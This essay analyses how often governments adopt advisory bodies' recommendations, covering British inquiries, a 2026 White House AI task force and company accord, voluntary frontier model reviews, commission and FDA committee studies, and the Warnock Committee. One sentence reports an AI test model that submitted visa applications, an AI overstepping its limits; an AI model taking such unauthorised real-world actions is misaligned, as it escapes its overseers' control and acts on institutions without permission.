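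### British public inquiries

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a British public inquiry can compel people to testify and hand over documents, but ministers have no legal duty to carry out its recommendations or even respond to them.

Parliament could follow up on inquiries' recommendations, but it rarely has. In *How public inquiries can lead to change*, a report for the think tank Institute for Government, Norris and Shepheard (2017) found that select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. In *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024), the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee recommended a new joint committee of both Houses to monitor what governments do with inquiries' recommendations.

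Some inquiry chairs have themselves tried to create a duty to respond. Brian Langstaff, who led the inquiry into infected blood, recommended in 2024 that the government commit to his recommendations within a year or explain why not. He also kept the inquiry open, and in 2025 he published a further report criticising the compensation scheme. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, asks institutions to reply within six months. These requests depend on publicity, and chairs can make them only until their inquiries close.

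The Grenfell Tower inquiry recommended that the government be legally required to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and select committees. The record would state what the government had done about each one, or why it had rejected it. In February 2025 the government agreed to publish a record of inquiry recommendations.

Grenfell also shows that a prompt reply may achieve little. After an earlier fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people, a coroner wrote to the responsible minister in March 2013 and recommended a review of the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. Recipients of such letters must explain within 56 days what they will do, or why they will do nothing. The minister replied within two months and promised new guidance by 2016–17. His department still had not published it in June 2017, when the fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people.

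There are good reasons not to make recommendations binding. An inquiry's chair doesn't answer to voters, and may not have to weigh the cost of a proposal against everything else a government pays for. A duty to respond avoids this problem because ministers can still refuse. But they can also accept a recommendation "in principle" and then forget about it. A better duty would require the government to name the official responsible for each accepted recommendation, set a date for completing it, and report again on that date.

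### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

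The White House AI task force has a very broad question and little time. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), it must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. The goal of preventing "overregulation", stated in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), also suggests to members which answers would be welcome.

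The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left out what powers the task force would have. But its leaders have powers of their own. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael helps decide how the Pentagon uses technology. Most advisers have to persuade officials like these to act, but these four can start on a measure themselves if they agree on it and existing law allows it.

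The members may not agree. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also a member, have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. Michael and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, another member, are wary of anything that could slow companies down. New York City's task force dealt with such divisions by writing recommendations vague enough for everyone to accept.

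*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. They end on 12 February 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so legislators who wait for the report will have to reintroduce their bills. A recommendation that needs money could also arrive too late for the president's budget request, which is legally due on 1 February, though presidents often miss that date.

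At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Council members Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have signed the voluntary safety accord that the task force is helping to carry out. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg (cited in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

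The task force has made deferral easier by commissioning a second report. If the council is late, the task force will have a reason to be late too, or to leave its hardest questions for the council.

The second report could also create the only legal duty to respond in the arrangement. The science council is a presidential committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so if it submitted a public report to Trump in February 2027, he would have the usual year to respond, until February 2028. The duty might not apply if the council gave its findings only to the task force or kept them secret.

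The Act probably doesn't cover the task force itself, because its members appear to be federal officials. The task force can therefore probably meet in private, though this may be less clear if Sacks no longer holds a federal post.

The task force has done more than study. That same week its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. According to Stan, its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

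### The accord with AI companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it calls for:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
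2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible and resembles how large companies check their accounts. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The signatories disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

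Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the accord to lead to an industry body that sets its own safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares this body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw that authority as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves, and wants public interest groups, companies that use AI and government laboratories to have a say.

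Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must join the financial authority, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most changes to its rules. A voluntary AI body would lack both requirements, and a company could leave whenever membership became inconvenient. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the government needs new powers over such a body, and the task force's answer will probably determine whether self-regulation has any force.

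### The voluntary model reviews

The government was already examining some advanced models before the task force existed. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of "covered frontier models". Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, developers can work with the government to find out whether a model is covered. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or approval before release.

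Some officials had considered a stricter system, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had floated an approval process like the one for new medicines. Industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and even an earlier draft of the order proposed only voluntary sharing.

The order did give some agencies tasks with deadlines. The personnel office, for example, had until 1 August to work on ways of hiring cybersecurity specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is more specific than the task force's mandate, but a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Some of the tasks resemble ones in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

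The White House finalised the framework for the reviews in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test how well advanced models can hack. The Commerce Department manages the reviews and, according to Curi's sources, has already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government therefore has some access to non-public information and some people who can use it, two of the four components of oversight capacity.

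Outsiders can't judge how good the reviews are, because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials could keep their tests classified and still publish a threshold so developers know whether a model will face review.

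Critics disagree about whether the reviews are really voluntary. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them voluntary "in name only". A company that wants government contracts or goodwill may feel unable to refuse. But that pressure works only while the White House cares about the reviews, and refusing would not break the order. Companies could therefore face the burdens of a licensing system without the public getting its protections, such as known criteria and a right of appeal.

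The reviews could still become the basis for binding rules. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order creates a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous, which any mandatory system would also need. Congress could later require companies to take a test that officials already know how to run. This would answer a common objection to early regulation, that nobody knows what to measure.

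### Kupor's case against fixed rules

Kupor, whom Curi describes as a co-chair, has given the clearest argument for not writing detailed rules now. He thinks the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that has unintended consequences. He told Curi that one outcome might be dividing AI regulation among existing federal agencies.

He is right that a detailed AI law can go out of date quickly. A law that covered only models above a certain size, for example, might miss later, smaller models that are just as dangerous. But this is a reason to write rules that an agency can update, as Congress often does. Congress can require companies to test for dangerous abilities and let an agency choose the tests. A duty to report serious incidents would rarely need updating, and the task force evidently values such reports, since it is building a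 system to receive them.

Kupor's argument could also justify delaying indefinitely. AI will still be changing in February 2027, probably faster, so anyone who accepts the argument in October can use it again to put off the next decision. To rule that out, he would need to say what the government could learn by February that would make a binding rule worth writing.

He and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can rival traditional oversight, because they have serious consequences under securities law. If a company's auditor tells the board that a safety control has failed and the company tells investors that it works, investors could sue. The risk of a lawsuit is a real incentive, but it protects investors better than anyone else, because a model could harm strangers without much affecting the company's value. Many disclosure duties also apply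 only to companies with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI said on the day of the accord that it would delay its stock market listing.

### What should be visible in February 2027

| Term of the task force | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A public 120-day deadline | Favours a decision |
| Leaders who already run agencies | Favours a decision, if they agree |
| A question covering all the risks and opportunities of AI | Allows deferral |
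| A second report from the science council | Allows deferral |
| A voluntary accord in the meantime | Allows deferral, because companies lose little by waiting |
| No publicly known date for the president's answer | Allows deferral |

When the 120 days end on 12 February, the simplest sign of a decision will be a public report that names an agency and a date for each recommendation. Journalists and legislators could check whether "The Commerce Department will publish reporting rules by June" had been carried out, but "Agencies should coordinate on incident reporting" would not commit any agency to a specific action.

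The early-warning system should be working by then. Companies need to know what counts as an incident and how quickly they must report it, and the public needs to know what happens to companies that miss the deadline. A warning that late reports "will not be tolerated" means little without a penalty. The accord's signatories should also be able to name their outside auditors.

The White House could publish the framework for model reviews, without the classified tests, at almost no cost. If the framework is still secret in February, the task force will have done little to help Congress or the public check the reviews. New staff or money for the Commerce Department's reviewers would be better evidence of lasting oversight capacity than another agreement with the companies.

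Bills in Congress can help show whether the task force has delayed anything. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security testing of advanced models, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. If sponsors reintroduce these bills in January and committee chairs say they are waiting for the task force, that would be deferral. If the bills fail for lack of votes, the task force may have played no part.

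The task force could also conclude that existing law is enough. Many people would dislike that answer, but if the report explained which laws cover which risks, the government would have made a decision that others could challenge. Extending the deadline would be much harder to defend, as would recommending further study without saying what the study needs to find out.

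## How often governments adopt recommendations

Governments that are required to respond to their advisers can still reject the advice. Studies of how often governments follow advice have found rates from about a tenth of recommendations to almost nine-tenths. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

### Half of commissions, a tenth of recommendations

Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic count in 1975, tracing the US government's response to 99 commissions. According to Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. The count treated a commission the same whether the government acted on one important recommendation or on everything it proposed.

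Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, spent two years tracing what happened to every unclassified proposal for reforming US intelligence between 1991 and 2001. The 340 proposals came from 12 studies. Zegart (2007) found that 268 of them, or 79%, produced no action. Agencies fully implemented 35, about 10%, before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other 37 led to some action short of full implementation. The studies included the FBI's strategic plan and reports by think tanks, so not all the proposals came from advisory bodies.

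Wolanin's half is a share of commissions and Zegart's tenth is a share of recommendations, so both could be true of the same government. Suppose a commission makes seven important recommendations and each has a 10% chance of being adopted. The chance that all seven fail is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so about 52% of such commissions would get at least one adopted. The number seven is only illustrative, and recommendations from one report probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the 52%.

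In *Spying Blind*, Zegart argues that political leaders knew about the terrorist danger but still couldn't get the changes they wanted. She blames resistance inside the agencies, the interests of politicians and career officials, and the way the American system divides power.

In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long argued that an earlier article of hers wrongly assumed the agencies needed reorganising. They pointed out that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat. A low adoption rate counts against a government only if the advice was good, and if they are right, some of the 268 recommendations were bad ideas that the government did well to ignore.

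### Tama's 51 national security commissions

Jordan Tama, whose terms "crisis commission" and "agenda commission" are used throughout writing on this subject, studied all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary panels that had at least one private citizen as a member and purely advisory power, which excluded the base closure commissions.

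*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply by Tama, describes Tama's two measures. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, in whole or in part, within two years. For the second, he asked commission members, their staff and government officials to rate the commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). He interviewed 209 people in all.

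The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, used these measures to test whether commissions have more effect if they follow a crisis, if the executive branch creates them, or if they have a narrow mandate. He also tested the rival explanation that expertise increases their effect. The results supported his three conditions, and he concluded that political credibility usually matters more than specialised knowledge.

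He thinks crises help because they make the status quo unpopular. Politicians then need a proposal they can agree on, and a unanimous report from respected Republicans and Democrats gives them one. Without a crisis, the people who benefit from current arrangements can usually block change. So the commissions that presidents appoint to relieve political pressure tend to produce more reform than those created to change policy.

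A president can appoint an executive commission within days, while Congress may take so long to create a panel and choose its members that interest has faded by the time the panel reports. Congressional panels also tend to be more divided. Congress still created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011, according to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

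Congress created the 9/11 Commission and gave it a broad mandate, which broke two of Tama's three rules, but the commission still came first. Its members agreed on a unanimous report and campaigned for it long after the commission closed. Harold Brown, who helped lead a commission on the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, told Tama that his group had not campaigned in this way: "I didn't do it. We didn't make a big push."

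Governments often fill AI advisory bodies with people who know the technology. Tama's conclusion about expertise suggests that a politically mixed panel of retired legislators might get more of its advice adopted than a panel of computer scientists. But he measured whether governments took the advice, not whether it was good, and a panel that doesn't understand AI could unanimously recommend a safety test that doesn't work.

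The impact scores are also rough. Some are based on two interviews, and the median number of interviews is six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, had worked for Brown's commission, which scored 2.78. He noted that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main proposals in the following year and a half. Johnson had a reason to defend his old employer, but Tama's two measures did give conflicting results for the terrorism commission. Tama replied that officials would have taken behind-the-scenes influence into account in their ratings. They may have, though people who served on a commission also have reason to remember it as important.

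The two-year limit also affects which recommendations count as adopted. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a terrorist attack on American soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman wrote a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and the act creating the Department of Homeland Security became law in November 2002. A six-month limit would have missed this. The two-year limit excludes any later adoption of the Iraq Study Group's main proposals, which President Bush rejected in 2006. Barack Obama, who had adopted them as his own plan, took office just over two years later.

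Tama (2013) released an extended version of his data in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*, so other researchers can check whether a different time limit would change the results.

### The case that commissions change little

Tama was arguing against a widespread view that governments ignore commission reports. The legal scholar Mark Fenster wrote in 2008 that the influence of commissions ranges "from marginal to nil" and that governments rarely turn their proposals into law. His claim fits Zegart's count but is hard to reconcile with Wolanin's, unless he counts a report as adopted only when a government accepts nearly all of it.

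In a book on five national security commissions, Kenneth Kitts described them as tools for damage control that help a president deflect criticism and stay in charge of policy. In *Commission the Truth*, a review of the book, Holland observes that presidents keep appointing such panels despite their mixed reputation, partly for "temporary shelter" from political storms.

A high adoption rate doesn't refute Kitts, because a president can appoint a commission to recommend what he already wants. In 1983 President Reagan used a panel led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to win congressional backing for the MX nuclear missile. Congress followed the panel's advice, and the panel may have changed votes there, but it didn't have to change Reagan's mind. The adoption of its advice is therefore weak evidence that a commission can persuade an unwilling president.

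However, presidents don't always control the commissions they appoint. After the 1967 Detroit riots, President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission, whose report blamed white society for the conditions in Black neighbourhoods and implied that Johnson's social programmes weren't working. The report sold more than two million copies but led to no significant change in policy. Fenster could cite the commission as support, but it is harder to reconcile with Kitts's account. So is the Robb-Silberman Commission, which Bush appointed to escape criticism and which led him to overrule the FBI.

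### Inquiries in Canada and three other countries

Researchers outside the United States have mostly compared small numbers of inquiries in depth. Gregory Inwood and Carolyn Johns edited a comparison of ten Canadian inquiries in 2014. The Mowat Centre (2016), a Canadian think tank, reported that the results ranged from "transformative and direct" changes in policy to "marginal and limited" effects, and concluded that inquiries had no simple relationship to policy change.

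In *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, Stark (2019) asked whether governments handled the next disaster better after an inquiry, which is a more demanding test than whether they adopted its advice. He chose four inquiries, partly because a similar crisis had later tested the reforms that followed each one.

| Inquiry | A change that followed | The next test |
|---|---|---|
| SARS Commission, Canada (2003 outbreak) | Better systems for tracking infectious disease | H1N1 flu in 2009; officials and outside experts credited the new systems |
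| Pitt Review, Britain (2007 floods) | A joint centre for forecasting floods | Storms in 2013–14; 11,000 properties flooded, with no recorded casualties |
| Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, Australia (2009 fires) | Clearer, faster warnings | A 2015 fire; 116 houses lost and nobody killed |
| Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission, New Zealand (2010 earthquake) | Standard inspections of damaged buildings | A 2016 earthquake; Wellington finished its inspections quickly |

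Stark interviewed 100 people, including inquiry staff, the ministers and officials who had to carry out the recommendations, and outside experts. He credited an inquiry with a change only if interviewees linked the two, and then looked for documents to support their accounts. He concluded that all four inquiries had made later failures less likely.

These four cases are good evidence that inquiries can work, but they are too few to show how often, and all four followed disasters. Stark warns that inquiries not prompted by a traumatic event may achieve less. Many of his witnesses were also judging their own reforms, although people outside central government often agreed with them. Some floods and fires are more dangerous than others, so a better result the second time may be partly due to luck.

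His most useful finding for AI is that the inquiries proposed many practical improvements but very few changes to the goals or values behind a policy. Inquiry staff told him this was deliberate, because officials find practical proposals harder to shelve. Roger Hargreaves, secretary of the Pitt Review, described the aim as "how do we make it impossible for them to say no?" To that end, the review costed its recommendations and supplied a plan for carrying them out.

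There were exceptions, such as the bushfire commission, which got the state of Victoria to put saving lives first when it fights fires. But an advisory body can raise its adoption rate by recommending only what officials will accept, and this probably explains some of the success in Stark's cases.

### Why governments shelve advice

*What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 works, including a study in which Stark found two reasons why governments had not carried out recommendations. Some recommendations went to front-line services without enough thought about whether local staff could do the work. Others needed so much adjustment in practice that they turned into a different policy.

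An AI task force could easily make both mistakes. If it told every city department to test its software for racial bias, a department with no statistician couldn't comply. The city might then let departments rely on the supplier's own tests, which would defeat the purpose.

Other researchers in the review found that an inquiry's length, its political environment and the interests of professional groups affected what happened to its advice, as did a change of government before it reported. In 1990, Liora Salter described the government as a silent member of the negotiations, because inquiries consider what it will accept before they write anything down.

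Consulting the people who will have to carry out a recommendation makes it more workable, though it also gives them a chance to talk the advisers out of it. A commission that asked AI companies and government departments what they could manage would learn a lot about cost, but it might drop a proposal for a new regulator because nobody it consulted wanted one.

### Drug committees, where someone can count the votes

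The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees offer the cleanest numbers, because a researcher can compare each committee's vote with the agency's decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compares the agency's decisions with its committees' recommendations from 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the committees met 759 times in those years and voted at 404 of the meetings. The agency went against its advisers in 22% of the 376 cases studied, and in three-quarters of these disagreements it was more restrictive than the committee. It disagreed more often when the committee was split. Members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference, so the agency doesn't seem to have discounted the votes of committees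 with more conflicts.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's decisions matched 88% of 298 votes. When the two disagreed, the agency had usually approved drugs its advisers had rejected, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The difference is probably due to follow-up time, since Zhang and colleagues followed each case for a year, while Daval and colleagues checked new drugs both after a year and in November 2022.

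| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 85% | 97% |
| Not approved after a no vote | 88% | 67% |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

The overall rate hardly changed, but the rate for negative votes fell by 21 percentage points. Half of the rejected drugs that the agency later approved took at least 700 days. New evidence may have emerged by then, so some of these approvals may not have overruled the committee. But the agency rarely asked the committee to review that evidence.

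Even 88% needs a comparison. By November 2022 the committees had voted yes on 71% of the new drugs and the agency had approved 78%. If the votes and the decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would still match about 62% of the time:

0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22 ≈ 0.62

Actual agreement is well above that, so the votes and decisions are connected, but this doesn't show who influenced whom. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, that they may be good at predicting what the agency would have done anyway, or that the agency may set up the committee to favour the decision it wants.

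The agency also chooses when to seek advice. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets the decline as a sign that the agency seeks outside advice strategically. If it stopped consulting committees on the drugs most likely to cause disagreement, its agreement rate would rise even if it were no more willing to follow advice.

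Agreement can also be a bad sign. In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or helped patients (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If the FDA follows the recommendation, its agreement rate will go up. Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones, because the FDA is changing who gives the advice. In September it announced a nationwide drive to recruit a wider range of committee members (FDA, 2026).

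Governments are unlikely to adopt a national AI commission's recommendations as often as a drug committee's. A drug committee answers one question about one product. The agency that asked has the legal power and staff to act on the answer, and it has to make a decision because a company is waiting for one. An AI commission may make dozens of recommendations to several departments and the legislature, many of which need new money or a new law. No single official can adopt them all, and if nobody acts, the old policy continues.

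Drug committees are a better guide to AI bodies with a narrower role, such as advising a regulator on whether a company can release a particular model. If such a body voted on the model's safety tests, researchers could compare its votes with the regulator's decisions, as they do for drug committees.

### One report, several adoption rates

An invented example shows how much an adoption rate can hide. A national AI commission makes 50 recommendations, and the government responds like this:

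| Kind of recommendation | Number | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as publishing guidance or holding a conference | 30 | 30 |
| Moderate, such as training inspectors or funding research | 15 | 0 |
| Structural: create a regulator, let it demand companies' test results, give it technical staff, fund it permanently, and make companies report serious incidents | 5 | 0 |

The government adopted 30 of the commission's 50 recommendations, or 60%, so ministers can truthfully say that they have adopted most of its advice. But they adopted none of the five structural recommendations, which are the ones that would have built oversight capacity. If the government had adopted only those five, it would have a working regulator despite an adoption rate of 10%.

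The 60% rate also depends on how the recommendations are divided and weighted. If the commission had split each easy recommendation in two, the government would have adopted 60 out of 80, or 75%. Counting each structural recommendation as worth ten of the others would lower the original rate to 32%, and counting it as worth 20 would lower it to 21%. These weights are a matter of opinion, so reporting a separate rate for each kind of recommendation is simpler.

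Counting partial adoption can raise the rate further. If the government piloted ten of the moderate recommendations on a small scale and counted them as partly adopted, it could claim 40 out of 50, or 80%. The same choice affects real studies such as Zegart's, where the rate is 10% if only full implementation counts and 21% if the 37 proposals in between count too.

Governments sometimes adopt a recommendation but leave out the important part. The 9/11 Commission wanted a director of national intelligence with real authority over the agencies. Congress created the post but withheld much of the control over budgets and staff. Glenn Hastedt, another of Tama's reviewers, wrote in 2012 that a civil liberties board that also came out of the commission's recommendations had been "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama. Tama counts a reform as a success once the government adopts it, because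 commissions have usually closed before anyone carries it out. This is fair to the commissions, but an AI office with no staff would count as a success just as one with 200 would.

A government may also adopt recommendations to do what it was going to do anyway, and a recommendation to do something already under way is almost certain to succeed. If departments had already planned 18 of the 30 easy recommendations, the commission could have caused at most 12 of the 50 changes, or 24%. Goodwin and colleagues note that a long inquiry may report after others have already dealt with many of the problems.

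Tama accepts that most commission proposals are not new. The idea of a national intelligence director goes back to at least 1971, but it gained political momentum only after the 9/11 Commission endorsed it. An idea's age therefore doesn't show whether a commission influenced its adoption. A better test is whether the government had committed itself before the report, with a draft bill, a budget line or a public date. Researchers would need to apply that test to each law credited to an advisory body, including those credited to the National Security Commission on AI.

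### Governments marking their own work

The government that received a recommendation often decides whether it counts as adopted. This is a weakness of the US database of federal advisory committees, which is self-reported.

In 2020 GAO compared the database with the records of 11 committees and found that about 29% of the cost entries for 2017 and 2018 did not match. It chose the committees partly for their cost and number of recommendations, so the rate may be different for the other 950 or so. Deciding whether an agency has "partly implemented" a recommendation takes more judgement than reporting a cost, and the agency has an interest in the answer.

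GAO also looked at nine committees that make recommendations to agencies. Eight tried to track what the agencies did with their advice, but many of the committees GAO reviewed did not publish all of this information online. The General Services Administration, which runs the federal advisory committee database, has since encouraged agencies to publish their responses and directed the public to the database's two "agency feedback" fields.

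These changes help readers find an agency's own account of what it did, but they don't assign anyone to check it. To find out whether an agency adopted a recommendation, a researcher still has to look for the rule, the budget or the new staff. The feedback fields are most useful as a list of claims to test.

### When a crisis causes both the commission and the reform

Tama links commissions' success most strongly to disasters, but this is also the hardest condition to interpret. A disaster can lead a government both to appoint a commission and to change the law, so the commission may get credit for a reform that would have happened anyway.

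Suppose that reform follows 70% of crises, with or without a commission, and happens in only 20% of quiet periods. Crisis commissions would seem to succeed 70% of the time and agenda commissions 20%, even if no commission had changed anything. Tama's statistics can't rule this out, because they only compare commissions with each other and don't include crises after which nobody appointed one.

His case studies give better evidence, because they follow the order of events. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, without waiting for a commission. But it did not overhaul the intelligence agencies until after the 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the commission's plan. The attacks alone were not enough to produce that reform, but they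 were probably necessary, given how little Zegart's 12 studies had achieved in the decade before.

A stronger test would compare the number of reforms after similar crises with and without a commission, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan did for news coverage in Britain. It would have the same selection problem, because the events that lead to inquiries are also the most likely to lead to reform.

Most AI advisory bodies have been agenda commissions, so Tama's evidence suggests they will bring about less change than the disaster inquiries that dominate this research. Australia's rapid review of the Medicare breach is an exception. It would get a perfect score on any simple count of adopted recommendations, although ministers had promised mandatory standards before they learned of the breach.

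## When earlier advisory bodies led to permanent institutions

A government can adopt most of a report's recommendations without hiring anyone new who understands the subject. When it creates a permanent institution, some staff, powers and records remain after the advisers leave. Advisory bodies have led to permanent institutions in British fertility treatment and American national security. In the 1970s, however, Congress replaced a proposed privacy agency with a temporary study, and in 1995 it closed its own office of technology experts by refusing to fund it.

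### The Warnock Committee and Britain's fertility authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. Scientists could now keep human embryos in a laboratory, and no British law controlled what they did with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* quotes the committee's mandate, which covered "recent and potential developments" in the field, their social, ethical and legal implications, and the safeguards they needed. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the members considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 letters and submissions from the public.

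In July 1984 the committee recommended a new statutory authority to license both fertility treatment and embryo research. Cave, a legal scholar at Durham University, notes that the committee wanted the authority to have executive as well as advisory powers. Although ministers had asked a broad question, they received a proposal for a specific institution with a defined job.

Parliament's first reaction was hostile. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) found that most speakers in both Houses that autumn were firmly against embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The vote approved the bill only in principle, and the bill never became law. Johnson was one of the Cambridge scientists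 who campaigned against it, so he is not a neutral historian, but he and Theodosiou worked from parliamentary records and archives, including Powell's papers.

Scientists responded to the threat of a ban by regulating themselves. An internal memo from late 1984 shows that officials at the Medical Research Council, a public funder of research, thought the responsible minister was worried about pressure for a moratorium and urgently wanted voluntary regulation. In March 1985 the council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It licensed clinics and research projects, and its members normally visited applicants before deciding, according to AIM25's archive catalogue, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. A minister told Parliament that the authority cost only £82,000 in its first year (Hansard 1986).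 But it had no legal force, and as late as January 1990 no legislation controlled IVF.

The scientists also kept campaigning, and in November 1985 they formed a group called Progress, which won the support of several disability charities. It increasingly emphasised that embryo research could lead to preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a way to test embryos for inherited disease before a pregnancy begins. In one poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. By January 1988, a Progress briefing for MPs had 28 lines on preventing disability and five on treating infertility. A London hospital announced the first pregnancy using the technique five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight had pushed scientists to develop preimplantation diagnosis.

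The government published its plans for legislation in 1987, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, describes creating the authority as crucial to passing the Act, because the authority made scientists answerable to the public. MPs who were uneasy about embryo research could vote to allow it under supervision.

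The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took up its full powers on 1 August 1991, seven years after Warnock's report. It had all four components of oversight capacity. It could refuse a licence, and working without one was a crime. It also had paid staff and could see what clinics and laboratories were doing. The health department expected it to cost about £1.17 million in its first full year, including £456,000 for staff, according to Hansard (1991). That was about 14 times the first-year cost of the voluntary body, not adjusted for inflation. Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology* records that the Authority had to recover half of its running costs from the centres it licensed.

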